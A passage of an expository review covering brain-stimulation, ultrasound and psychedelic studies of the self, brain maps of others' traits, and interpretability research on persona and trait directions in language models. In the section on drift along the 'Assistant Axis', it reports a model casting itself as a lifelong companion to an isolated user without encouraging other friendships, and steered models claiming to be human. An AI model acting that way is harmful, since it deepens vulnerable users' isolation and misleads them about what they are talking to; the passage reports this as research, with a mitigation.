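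| Participants | Stimulation of the medial prefrontal cortex | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Single pulses | Sham and other sites | Less self-enhancement |
| 10 women | Single pulses | Sham and other sites | Less self-enhancement, only for words about status or power |
| 18 | Single pulses | Other sites | Less self-enhancement |
| 14 | One pulse per second for 14 minutes | Sham | Less negative self-evaluation |
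| 75 men | Weak direct current for 20 minutes | Sham | No specific effect on self-judgement |

In the first three experiments, stimulation made people judge themselves less favourably. In the fourth, it reduced negative self-judgements, which should make a self-description more flattering. Bao and colleagues suggest that prefrontal stimulation may dampen emotional reactions to both good and bad information about oneself. That could explain both results, but the fourth experiment also used a different kind of stimulation.

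Mainz and colleagues' result is weak evidence against an effect. If they divided their 75 men equally between two directions of current and sham stimulation, each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.79 standard deviations. The study was also not a direct replication, because a weak current affects the brain differently from a magnetic pulse.

Bao and colleagues had some concerns about bias in all 27 of the studies they reviewed, mainly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. The medial prefrontal results are promising but need a larger, preregistered test. Participants described themselves differently, but none of these experiments established that their character had changed.

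### Reaching the posterior cingulate

Newer methods can reach deeper into the midline. Bellaali and colleagues tested 12 volunteers using a coil with two angled loops, designed for deep stimulation. On one visit they received 40 seconds of rapid pulses aimed at the right posterior cingulate cortex, and on another a sham. About 15 minutes later, the region's functional connectivity with eight areas was lower after real stimulation than after the sham. Six of these areas were in the default mode network.

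The evidence is less convincing when the network is divided into regions chosen in advance. Three of the 78 regions differed at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and none passed a correction for the number of tests. The volunteers also did no task about themselves, so the experiment can't show what the change in connectivity meant for them.

Focused ultrasound uses sound waves that meet at a point inside the head. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound to the posterior cingulate cortex modulates default mode network* (2024), Lord, Sanguinetti and colleagues aimed it 55 millimetres below the scalp. Fifteen volunteers received five 30-second periods of ultrasound, and another 15 had an unplugged device held against their heads. The researchers scanned everyone before and after.

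Connectivity along the midline fell significantly in the ultrasound group but not in the sham group. However, the two groups' changes did not differ significantly from each other, so the study does not establish that ultrasound caused the drop. With 15 people in each group, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect.

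Afterwards, the volunteers rated 21 statements about their experience. The ultrasound group gave higher ratings to three: "I saw events from my past", "My sense of time was distorted" and "I lost all sense of ego". With 21 tests, we should expect about one difference by chance. The p-value for the ego statement was 0.020, well above the threshold of 0.0024 set by a strict correction for 21 tests.

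Eleven of the 15 people in the ultrasound group guessed they had received real stimulation, compared with three of 15 in the sham group. Lord and colleagues think the unusual experiences helped people guess. Some people may also have noticed a difference between the real and sham procedures and then expected to feel something. The beam was probably less specific than its target suggests, because the skull shifted the focus towards the surface and the beam may have affected the neighbouring precuneus.

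Two later preprints combine ultrasound with meditation. Lord, Lord and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitating Mindfulness Training with Ultrasonic Neuromodulation*, randomly assigned 24 beginners to a two-week programme with or without active ultrasound. Active stimulation made the default mode network more separate from a network involved in controlling attention, and this change predicted more self-reported acceptance and longer voluntary practice. Ehmann, Lord and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Meditative Development with Transcranial Focused Ultrasound*, studied 28 experienced meditators at a ten-day retreat. Their trait mindfulness scores rose, but ten days of silent meditation could have raised them without ultrasound. The participants' daily reports differed between days with and without stimulation, which is more informative, although expectation might also explain that difference.

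### Ego dissolution and how researchers measure it

Psychedelic drugs can change people's experience of themselves far more than magnetic stimulation can. The classic psychedelics, which include psilocybin (from magic mushrooms), LSD, mescaline and DMT, act mainly by activating the 5-HT2A serotonin receptor. At higher doses, people may experience ego dissolution, the temporary loss of the sense of being a self separate from the rest of the world.

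Researchers usually measure ego dissolution by questionnaire after the drug has worn off, often with the Five Dimensional Altered States of Consciousness scale. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*, a review of the imaging research, describes three main themes in the scale: oceanic boundlessness, anxious ego dissolution and changes in perception. Each contains narrower themes, 11 in all. The questionnaire that Lord and colleagues used in their ultrasound study is more direct, with statements such as "I felt like I was merging with my surroundings".

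The choice of questionnaire matters because very different experiences can be reported as ego dissolution. A woman who feels blissfully united with the room and a man who panics because he is losing control may both say that their ego dissolved. A correlation between brain scans and "ego dissolution" scores could therefore partly reflect bliss or fear.

These questionnaires also provide very little information about traits. A person could lose all sense of being someone in particular for an hour and be just as generous, stubborn or shy the next day.

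### What brain scans found

Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2012) injected volunteers with 2 milligrams of psilocybin during one brain scan and a placebo during another. Psilocybin reduced blood flow in the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex and weakened the connection between the two regions. Larger changes accompanied stronger effects on the volunteers' experience, which Lord and colleagues describe as changes in the self. These findings were an important reason researchers linked ego dissolution to the default mode network.

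The sample was small for measuring a correlation across people. The latest pooled analysis lists a group of 15 for this study. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be significant, and the true correlation has to be about 0.67 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. As in small brain-wide association studies, a significant correlation is likely to be an overestimate.

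Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2016) studied LSD using global connectivity, a region's average correlation with the rest of the brain. *The Role of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Ego Dissolution* reports that changes in the angular gyrus, a parietal area, and in the insula correlated with ego dissolution. The angular gyrus belongs to the default mode network, but researchers usually assign the insula to the salience network, which helps people notice what matters, so this well-known correlation involves more than one network. *The modular mind and psychiatry* reports that LSD also made the brain's networks less separate from one another.

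Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain*, scanned a few volunteers many times before, during and after a 25-milligram dose of psilocybin, so they could compare each brain on the drug with its own normal variation. They also gave the volunteers methylphenidate, a stimulant, on another occasion. Connectivity changed more than three times as much after psilocybin as after methylphenidate, and the change was greatest in the default mode network. The change after psilocybin was smaller when the volunteers did a simple perceptual task. The connection between the front of the hippocampus and the default mode network stayed weaker for weeks.

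### What the pooled data changed

*An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function* (2026), the largest analysis so far, combined 11 datasets with 267 participants from five countries, including the scans by Carhart-Harris and by Siegel. The researchers processed all the original scans in the same way, instead of pooling published results, and estimated how certain each effect was across drugs and studies.

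The most consistent change was stronger connectivity between networks that are usually fairly separate. The default mode network and a frontoparietal network involved in control became more strongly connected with networks for vision, touch and movement. So did the caudate and the putamen, two deep structures involved in selecting actions.

Earlier studies often reported that the default mode network "disintegrates" under psychedelics, meaning its parts become less connected to one another. The mega-analysis gives this idea limited support. Connectivity fell most consistently within the networks for vision and movement, while the estimated change within most of the default mode network was small and often close to zero. The mega-analysis suggests that earlier work may have overestimated how reliable such reductions are, though many of those studies measured connectivity in another way.

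This doesn't necessarily contradict Siegel's result. The mega-analysis used the same network map for everyone, which can hide changes because the networks' positions differ between people. Scanning the same person repeatedly avoids much of this problem, but a study of a few people can't show how common the change is.

### Objections to the imaging evidence

Psychedelics change so many connections at once that it is hard to say which of them matters for ego dissolution. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect* lists several correlates from different studies:

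- weaker connections between the parahippocampal and retrosplenial cortex, which are both involved in memory
- weaker connections between the medial temporal lobe and the rest of the cortex
- disintegration of the salience network
- less communication between the hemispheres
- higher global connectivity

These could all be parts of one broad change. But measurements of global connectivity, at least, have not reliably shown where the drugs act. The mega-analysis describes one research group that found increases in regions for abstract thought and decreases in sensory regions, and another that found roughly the reverse. In a separate comparison of three datasets, no increase in connectivity between networks appeared in all three.

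Head movement, breathing and blood flow can also create misleading results. Suppose that the signals of two brain regions are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, but that a shared disturbance with variance s affects both. Their correlation will be

r = s / (1 + s)

If a drug makes someone restless and s rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the correlation rises from 0.09 to 0.23, although the activity of nerve cells in the two regions is no more related than before. Psychedelics pose a particular problem because they activate a kind of serotonin receptor that blood vessels also have. They might therefore change the blood response as well as the nerve cell activity it is supposed to measure.

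The mega-analysis excluded scans with too much movement. It analysed the rest both with and without removing the average signal of the whole brain, a step that reduces shared disturbances but can also remove real activity. Connectivity between the default mode and sensory networks increased either way. Connectivity between the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and sensory networks leaned towards a decrease without this step and towards an increase with it.

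Psychedelics raised some correlations and lowered others, such as those between visual and movement networks. A disturbance shared by the whole brain would tend to raise them all, so the changes are less likely to be purely an artifact. This doesn't rule out local effects on blood vessels. To check for those, researchers would need to measure the brain's electrical or magnetic activity directly.

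Almost everyone can tell whether they have taken a strong dose of a psychedelic or a placebo. Volunteers who have heard about ego dissolution may expect it, and this could affect both their experience and their answers. Siegel's use of methylphenidate partly addresses this problem by showing that not every noticeable drug produces the same changes. But methylphenidate is a stimulant and feels quite different from psilocybin, so volunteers could probably still tell which one they had taken.

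The drug changes the brain and the experience together, so the direction of cause would be uncertain even with perfect measurements. Some changes in connectivity may produce ego dissolution, while others may result from the fear or wonder that ego dissolution causes.

### Do psychedelics change traits?

Some researchers think a psychedelic experience can cause personality changes that last long after the drug has worn off. *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry*, a review of clinical research, links such changes to experiences of ego dissolution. The idea became popular after MacLean and colleagues reported in 2011 that openness had increased in people who had a mystical experience on psilocybin, and was still higher more than a year later. But researchers cannot randomly assign people to have a mystical experience, so those who had one may have differed from the others in ways that also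 made their openness more likely to rise.

A controlled trial gives less reason to think that psilocybin has a special effect on traits. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment for depression* (Weiss et al., 2023) compared people who had psilocybin therapy with people who took escitalopram, a standard antidepressant. Neuroticism fell in both groups, and the treatments did not differ convincingly in their effect on personality. Recovery from depression could explain much of the fall in neuroticism, because people who are less sad and anxious will score lower on it whatever helped them recover. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference between the treatments.

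### A judgement, an experience or a character

Magnetic stimulation mostly disturbed people's judgements about themselves, such as how quickly they retrieved a self-description, how flattering it was, or which blended faces they accepted as their own. Psychedelics disturb the experience of being a self, and ultrasound may do so slightly. Showing that any of these methods had changed someone's character would require a different kind of evidence.

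A trait questionnaire filled in by the volunteer would not be enough to show a change in behaviour. If stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex makes people judge themselves more harshly, a volunteer might rate herself as less hard-working afterwards, which would lower her conscientiousness score even if she worked as hard as ever. Someone who has taken psilocybin might call himself more open because the experience changed how he sees himself. Repeated ratings over several months by friends who don't know which treatment the person received could show whether the person's behaviour had changed too.

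## How brains and language models map other people's traits

People can rate a friend's behaviour because they have formed an idea of what she is like. That idea also lets them guess whether she would laugh or complain if a stranger spilled a drink on her. Researchers have studied how people organize such ideas, first with ratings and then with brain scans, and have recently looked for the same organization inside a language model.

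### Warmth, competence and similarity

People's judgements of one another's traits overlap, so psychologists could condense trait words into the Big Five. The stereotype content model, an influential theory of how people see others, uses only two dimensions, warmth and competence. Each person becomes a point on a map of such dimensions, and people close together on it should seem alike.

Suppose that a woman rates her doctor 6 for warmth and 7 for competence, an absent-minded friend 6 and 3, and a swindler 1 and 6. The distance between two of them is

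√((difference in warmth)² + (difference in competence)²)

To find out whether her brain organizes people in a similar way, researchers can use representational similarity analysis, the method that Levorsen and colleagues adapted to study self-judgement. They scan her while she thinks about each person and correlate the brain patterns for each pair. The results might look like this:

| Pair | Distance in ratings | Similarity of brain patterns |
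|---|---|---|
| Doctor and friend | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Doctor and swindler | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Friend and swindler | 5.8 | 0.3 |

The closer two people are in her ratings, the more similar their brain patterns, so the map fits. Researchers measure the fit by correlating the two columns. Real studies have many more pairs, since 60 people make 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770. The method compares only similarities, so researchers don't need to know which voxel corresponds to which rating. They can therefore compare systems as different as a set of questionnaires and a language model.

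A dimension can explain much of the variation in ratings without mattering much to people's overall impressions. Kim, Young and Anzellotti (2022) tested this in *Exploring the Representational Structure of Trait Knowledge Using Perceived Similarity Judgments* by asking volunteers how similar two people were overall and checking which of 13 traits predicted the answers. The best predictors for famous people differed from those for strangers described by a single act, such as losing their temper at a barista. Ratings of the strangers depended largely on whether the act was good or bad. The traits people use to compare others may therefore depend on how much they know about them.

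### Predicting what a character will do

Hassabis, Spreng and colleagues (2013) looked for brain patterns that represent another person's personality in *Imagine All the People*. According to Harvard Magazine's *How We Use Memory in Social Settings* (2013), they introduced 19 volunteers to four invented people who differed in extraversion and agreeableness. The volunteers saw each person's name and photograph, and OnFiction's *mental models* (2015) adds that they learned the personalities from 12 statements, such as "Is outgoing, sociable". In the scanner, they imagined how each person would act in situations such as spilling a drink in a bar.

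*The medial prefrontal cortex in constructing personality models* (Freeman and Stolier, 2014) summarizes a study by Hassabis and colleagues in which volunteers imagined four different people. Activity patterns in the front part of the medial prefrontal cortex showed which person a volunteer was imagining. Patterns in the posterior cingulate cortex distinguished agreeable from disagreeable people, while patterns in the left temporal lobe and the upper medial prefrontal cortex distinguished extraverts from introverts. Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the brain combines separate traits into a model of the whole person and uses it to predict behaviour.

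Freeman and Stolier doubt that the patterns necessarily represent traits. Volunteers may have imagined the extraverts in a better mood, or disliked the disagreeable people, and the classifier could have detected either. The four-way result also has a simpler problem, because each combination of traits belonged to only one person. The classifier could have succeeded using a pattern that identified the person, even if that pattern contained nothing about personality. A better test would include several people with each combination and more than two levels of each trait.

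### Dimensions of mental states and of people

Later studies used many more items. Diana Tamir, Mark Thornton and two colleagues studied how people think about others' mental states, such as embarrassment or planning. According to Thornton's *Pop summary of Tamir, Thornton, Contreras & Mitchell (2016) PNAS*, online volunteers rated 166 states on 16 dimensions from existing theories, and the team condensed those dimensions to four. Twenty people then judged, while in the scanner, which of two events would cause more of a given state in someone else. For embarrassment, the two events might be forgetting a name and snorting while laughing. Each person made 16 of these judgments for each of 60 states.

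Three of the four dimensions predicted which states produced similar brain patterns:

- rationality, or how rational or emotional the state is
- social impact, or how intense and social it is
- valence, or how positive or negative it is

After a correction for noise, the three dimensions accounted for about 47% of the variation in how the brain represented the states. In 2020 the researchers pooled four datasets with more than 113 participants and compared 58 candidate dimensions. Roughly the same three performed best, explaining 80% of the variance that was reliable across the studies. They also predicted which words for mental states have similar meanings, as measured by statistics of ordinary text. A related study, *The representational structure of mental states generalizes across target people* (2021), found that brain patterns for mental states were stable regardless of who was experiencing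 the state and whether volunteers read a description or saw a picture.

Thornton and Jason Mitchell applied the same approach to people. In their first study, which Thornton describes in *Using the brain to map our understanding of 'person-space'*, volunteers imagined 20 people they knew in six settings, such as at the beach or in a doctor's waiting room. Certain brain regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex, responded consistently to the same person across settings. But the results only tentatively supported established theories of how people judge one another.

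In the second study, published in 2018, 29 people judged 60 public figures, for example how much the television presenter Bill Nye would like to learn karate. A separate group of 869 people rated the figures on 13 traits, which the researchers reduced to power, valence and sociality. They then modelled the activity of each voxel as

activity = a × power + b × valence + c × sociality

The researchers estimated the weights a, b and c from some of the figures and used them to predict the brain's response to the other figures. The predictions were well above chance, even for participants whose scans they had not used to fit the model. Four older theories, including one based on warmth and competence, also predicted well, but the new combination did best, reaching about two-thirds of the highest accuracy the noise in the scans would allow. Thornton thinks two-thirds is probably an overestimate.

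The second study may have worked better because it had more data and more reliable ratings. It is also possible that people think about celebrities in terms of a few broad dimensions but about their friends in more specific ways.

### People as sums of their usual states

The dimensions that worked for public figures also predicted brain patterns for mental states, which suggested a closer connection. Thornton, Weaverdyck and Tamir (2019), in *The brain represents people as the mental states they habitually experience*, proposed that thinking about a person combines the patterns for the states that person is often in:

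pattern for a person = sum of (frequency of a state × pattern for that state)

For Bill Nye, the researchers multiplied the pattern for patience by 0.086, the pattern for embarrassment by 0.077, and so on, then added the results. These multipliers were frequencies taken from online ratings. The state patterns came from two groups of volunteers, one of 20 and one of 28. The researchers compared the sums with the patterns for public figures in the 29 people from the earlier study.

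The sums resembled the pattern for the right person more than the patterns for other people. The correlation with the right person's pattern was higher by an average of only 0.021 with one set of states and 0.036 with the other, but the difference was quite consistent across participants. Usual states were also better than the three trait dimensions at predicting which people produced similar brain patterns, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.07. Both are low because individual scans are noisy. After adjusting for the noise, Thornton and colleagues estimated that usual states accounted for 70% of the variance that could be explained. A follow-up, *Neural representations of situations and mental states are composed of sums*, treats states and situations as sums of the actions that go with them.

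Traits remained a strong predictor, so these results don't show that people understand others without using traits. Some traits also have no matching state. For example, Thornton and colleagues point out that it would be odd to say someone is "feeling trustworthy".

If DeYoung is right that a trait is a tendency to return to a typical level, tracking how often someone is cheerful or anxious is a sensible way to learn their traits. But the frequencies in this study were other people's guesses about Bill Nye's mental states, not measurements, so the sums could match the volunteers' brain patterns just as well if everyone were wrong about him.

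### The map inside a language model

Language models learn from text that people have written, much of it about other people, so they might acquire a similar map. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing the ratings of fictional characters with trait directions in Qwen 2.5-7B. The ratings came from an online quiz with 3.4 million participants. Each scale ran between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. The main steps were:

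1. They averaged the ratings of 2,000 characters on each scale. Half of these averages rested on 26 ratings or more.
2. They correlated every pair of scales across the characters. If kind characters also tend to be forgiving, for example, the two scales have a high correlation.
3. For each scale, another language model wrote ten everyday scenarios. Qwen responded to each scenario three times in the role of each of ten characters, five from either end of the scale. One instruction told it that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning.
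4. A third model rated the responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those that clearly showed the intended end.
5. They subtracted the mean activation at layer 20 for one end from that for the other, which gave usable directions for 385 scales.
6. They correlated every pair of directions across their 3,584 numbers.

Finally, Geng and colleagues compared the 73,920 correlations from the human ratings with the model's 73,920. The two sets correlated at 0.77, and none of 10,000 random shuffles of the scales produced a correlation close to that. Synonyms explain only a little of the match, since the correlation was still 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs of scales from the same cluster of near-synonyms. The match was best for scales such as empath–psychopath and worst for ones that hardly describe a personality, such as Coke–Pepsi.

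The choice of characters is a bigger concern, because the researchers picked them using the same human ratings they later compared with the model. If raters consider Baelish both cunning and manipulative, he may be used to produce both directions, which will then resemble each other partly for that reason. Geng and colleagues checked this with 220 scales that also worked without names. Instructions that gave only the trait produced a correlation of 0.635, compared with 0.775 when they also named a character. The human correlations therefore accounted for about 40% of the variance in the model's correlations without names and 60% with them.

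Some of the increase may come from better examples. Without a character to play, Qwen often failed to produce enough clear examples of harmful traits, which Geng and colleagues attribute to its safety training. But 0.635, still a substantial match, is the safer estimate of how much of the human structure the model has learned.

Two axes accounted for much of the variation among the 385 directions. The first explained 37% and separated traits like knowledgeable and precise from traits like ignorant and vague. The second explained 22% and separated warm and forgiving from cold and vengeful. These axes resemble competence and warmth. Their relative size depends partly on the quiz, since more scales about intelligence would probably make the first axis larger. The model's map also has more than two dimensions, since covering 90% of the variation takes 21.

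The correlation of 0.77 doesn't show that the model's map is closer to the human one than the brain's is, because Geng and colleagues compared precise activations with averages over many raters, while the brain studies used noisy scans of a few dozen people. Geng and colleagues also compared the model only with people's reports, whereas Alcalá-López, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge*, compared a model with brain activity. They had 30 people listen to definitions of 36 traits and imagine someone who fitted each one, and they put the same definitions through GPT-2, an early language model. Traits with similar activations in GPT-2 tended to have similar brain patterns in parts of the temporal lobes. These regions also process language, so the match may partly reflect the wording of the definitions.

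Geng and colleagues expect other systems trained on human language to develop the same two axes, but they studied only one small model. They also did not test whether the model uses this structure when it writes.

### A concept of cruelty or a cruel character?

The pattern that represents Bill Nye's curiosity in a volunteer's brain is separate from whatever makes Nye curious, which is in his own brain. This distinction is easier to miss in a language model, because the activations that represent a cruel person in a story and those that produce a cruel reply are in the same system. A direction for cruelty could therefore encode the meaning of the word "cruel", underlie a cruel character that the model itself displays, or do both.

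Geng and colleagues gave Qwen lines spoken by 256 fictional characters whom they had not used to find the directions, and measured how well the activations matched each direction. The profiles agreed modestly with the human ratings, with a median correlation of 0.33 across all 385 scales. The model was reading someone else's words and had not been told to play a role, so the directions are not confined to its own character.

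Little John, Robin Hood's loyal companion, was mistakenly read as cold because his lines are blunt. If the model had simply recognized him and retrieved his reputation, he should have come out as warm. The directions seem to respond to how a speaker sounds. This makes sense because the model predicts the next token in both the text it reads and the text it writes, so the same representation of a speaker's manner could be useful for both.

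This leaves at least three things that a direction for cruelty might track, and an experiment could separate them by varying who is speaking and what they are speaking about:

| What the model does | If it tracks the topic | If it tracks any speaker's manner | If it tracks only the model's own manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes kindly about a cruel man | High | Low | Low |
| Reads a user's cruel remarks about a kind man | Low | High | Low |
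| Writes cruelly about a kind man | Low | High | High |

A direction that tracked only the model's own manner could still reflect a role the model was playing. To connect the direction with the Assistant, the character the model displays by default, researchers would have to measure it in ordinary conversations without role instructions. They could then check whether it predicts the model's behavior in other situations and whether it differs between versions trained to have different characters.

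Steering could provide more direct evidence if researchers tested judgements as well as behaviour. If adding the direction made the model's replies crueller but left its ratings of fictional characters' cruelty unchanged, the direction would affect the model's manner but not its concept of cruelty. If the ratings changed too, the manner and the concept would probably share a mechanism. Sun and Zhang's separate directions for a model's own altruism and the altruism it predicts in others are suited to this kind of test.

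If steering made the model's replies more cruel, that alone would not show that the direction underlies the model's usual character, because steering might make the model play a cruel role.

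## Experiments on persona directions in language models

Researchers can distinguish a role from a model's usual character by mapping both in the same activation space. Lu and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open models from different developers. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

### A map of 275 roles

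Lu and colleagues told each model to play 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive. For each role, they combined five versions of the instruction with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 responses. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. They then averaged the activations for full and partial performances separately, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

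To find the main ways in which the roles differed, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Although the space has thousands of dimensions, between 4 and 19 of these components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among the roles. But the components explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations during ordinary Assistant responses. Most of the rest probably concerns the content and grammar of the text.

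The first component runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants. Coordinates can't be compared directly between models, so Lu and colleagues measured how strongly each role was associated with each component and correlated the results across models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. The second component separates collectives such as a swarm from individuals such as a teenager in Qwen and Llama, which correlated at 0.89, but Gemma's was different. For the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and Gemma's was nearly unrelated to either.

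The models therefore share one main dimension of character and differ on the finer ones. Their agreement on the main dimension may be partly due to the method, because all three models received the same instructions. The vectors also included partial performances, in which the model still identified as an AI, and this may have made similarity to the Assistant account for more of the variation.

When the models answered the same questions without a role, their average activation on the first component was 3% of the way into the range of the roles, measured from the most extreme role. On the next nine components, it was well inside the range. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation of these default responses minus the mean activation of the fully played roles. The traits closest to the Assistant differ among the three models and include calm and methodical for Gemma,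 pensive and educational for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama.

To find out where the map comes from, the researchers tested base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. They fed the base version of Gemma responses written by the finished version and found nearly the same components as in the finished version. This shows that the base model already distinguishes the roles when it reads them, but it might not play them in the same way.

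A second test steered two base models towards the Assistant while they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering made them write more about being therapists or consultants and less about religious purposes. When they completed "I would describe myself as", they mentioned agreeable traits, such as being friendly and kind, more often. The Assistant seems to build on helpful human characters that the models had already learned from their training text.

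### Steering and drift along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues next steered the finished models away from the Assistant. They chose 50 roles that the models usually adopt while identifying as an AI, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen gave its own name and its developer's, but with steering it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Qwen tended to claim to be human, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally often. Under very strong steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

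This is good evidence that the axis controls the name and identity in the model's answers, but weaker evidence that it controls traits, because the answers could use the name Alex Carter and be just as patient and methodical as before.

A model's position on the axis also changes without steering. The researchers had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

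The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variance in the position of the next response, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous response. The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. The Assistant could still be stable if, like a trait in DeYoung's theory, it tends to return to a typical level. Responses to requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations tended to be near the Assistant end, so an ordinary request would probably bring back a model that had drifted away.

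Drift can still do harm while it lasts. In one conversation a simulated user became more and more isolated, and Qwen presented itself as a companion for life without encouraging other friendships. Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages while applying a rule they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the rule moves a response at 3 up to 5 and leaves one at 6 unchanged. With capping, Qwen remained supportive but suggested contact with other people. The best settings did not lower the models' overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

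### Does a direction that detects a trait also control it?

The Assistant Axis is not a Big Five trait, but other researchers have looked for those too. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano. This gave every character five trait scores and a description in its own words. The model then answered ten questions in a manner consistent with each description, and for each trait the researchers fitted the equation

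score = w · a + b

where a is the activation, averaged over characters with the same score, b is a constant and w is the direction for the trait. Researchers call this kind of readout a linear probe.

The five directions were nearly at right angles to one another. They also separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait, although the researchers had not used these adjectives to find the directions. However, the trait scores came from Llama itself, so the directions reflect its ratings of characters such as Tony Soprano, and those ratings may be wrong.

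To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. Steering with the best direction for extraversion moved the choices steadily from one kind to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering made no difference at any strength they tried. Steering also seemed to have little effect on open-ended answers, though the researchers inspected these without scoring them.

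Feng and colleagues had much more success. They computed a direction for each end of the five traits from the difference between two means, and another model rated how strongly the steered responses showed the trait. These are some of the ratings, out of 100:

| Direction | α = −1 | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
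| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model was already so dependable that steering could hardly make it more so, and it remained fairly unselfish even under strong steering. Feng and colleagues attribute both results to its training. On a separate benchmark of everyday situations, their steering scored 9.60 on average, compared with 9.61 for retraining the model for each trait and 8.39 for a one-adjective instruction.

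One likely reason for the different results is that Frising and Balcells added their direction only at the last token of the prompt, while Feng and colleagues kept adding theirs while the model generated its response. Another is that the best direction for measuring a trait need not be the best one for changing it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is the level of extraversion plus the formality of the text, and the second is formality alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives extraversion, so a perfect probe uses the direction (1, −1). But extraverted and introverted responses of equal formality differ only in the first number, so the difference between their means points along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction would make the text less formal as well as more extraverted.

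The role of context is less clear than the first study suggests. Feng and colleagues also steered models that had been given a character, such as a food-truck owner. Before each reply, the model predicted which traits would suit the situation and was steered accordingly. Judges preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73–91% of comparisons, depending on the model. This steering pushed in the same direction as the character description and the situation, whereas Frising and Balcells tried to push a character against its description, which is presumably harder.

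Harada and Hamada (2026) compare reading and control more directly in *Psychological Concept Neurons*. They asked Llama 3 8B to name the trait measured by each of 60 statements from a Big Five questionnaire, then looked for neurons that responded selectively to statements about one trait. A neuron in a language model is a single computing unit, far simpler than a nerve cell. They then raised the activity of neurons selective for a different trait and lowered the activity of those selective for the correct one. For some traits, this changed a probe's reading from the correct trait to the other one in more than 80% of cases.

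The label the model wrote was harder to change. Similar interventions produced the intended label about half the time at best, even though they involved 30% of the most selective neurons in the whole model. They also often produced the name of a third trait, usually extraversion. Changing a single layer strongly affected the probe's reading but had almost no effect on the label.

### Layers, attention heads and neurons

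Besides neurons, each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers have looked for traits in all of these parts:

| Study | What the model did | What the researchers found | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and Hamada | Sorted questionnaire items by trait | A probe could read the trait | From about a fifth of the way through to the end |
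| Harada and Hamada | The same | Most of the selective neurons | Layers 6–11 and 16–19 of 32 |
| Cintas and colleagues | Read statements that did or did not fit a persona | The two kinds of statement differed most | The final third of the layers |
| Izawa and colleagues | Wrote in a persona | Three attention heads had a large effect | Layer 20 of 28 in Qwen, layer 14 of 32 in Llama |

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025), Cintas, Rateike and colleagues gave three models statements representing 14 personas. Five of the personas were Big Five traits, and the others were ethical or political views. The models' representations of statements that matched a persona and statements that didn't were furthest apart in the late layers. This seems to contradict Harada and Hamada's finding that traits are readable in early layers.

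The conflict depends partly on how separation is measured. For conscientiousness in Llama, the distance grew from 0.37 near the start of the network to 27.5 at the end. But every layer adds to the activation, so distances can grow just because activations get larger. A separation score that ignores overall size and has a maximum of 1 rose only from 0.64 to 0.81, so the statements were already fairly distinct near the start. Harada and Hamada explain the conflict differently, suggesting that recognizing a trait in a statement needs less processing than producing text in character.

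The late layers also provide only limited evidence that traits are separable. Cintas and colleagues searched Llama's last activation, which has 4,096 numbers, for those that best marked each persona. For agreeableness, these numbers distinguished agreeable from disagreeable statements almost perfectly. But when the researchers tried to pick out agreeable statements from ones that matched the other four traits, only 42% of their selections were correct, compared with 90% for neuroticism, the least flattering of the five. Some of the numbers may mark a feature that several traits share, such as sounding like a pleasant person.

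The trait neurons that Harada and Hamada identified overlap less, but they don't match how traits go together in people. Agreeable people also tend to be conscientious, which DeYoung attributes to a shared higher-order trait, Stability. In Llama, the neurons for these two traits overlapped relatively little, while those for extraversion overlapped more with the neurons for several other traits. So even if the model has learned the human pattern, its neurons are not organized in the same way.

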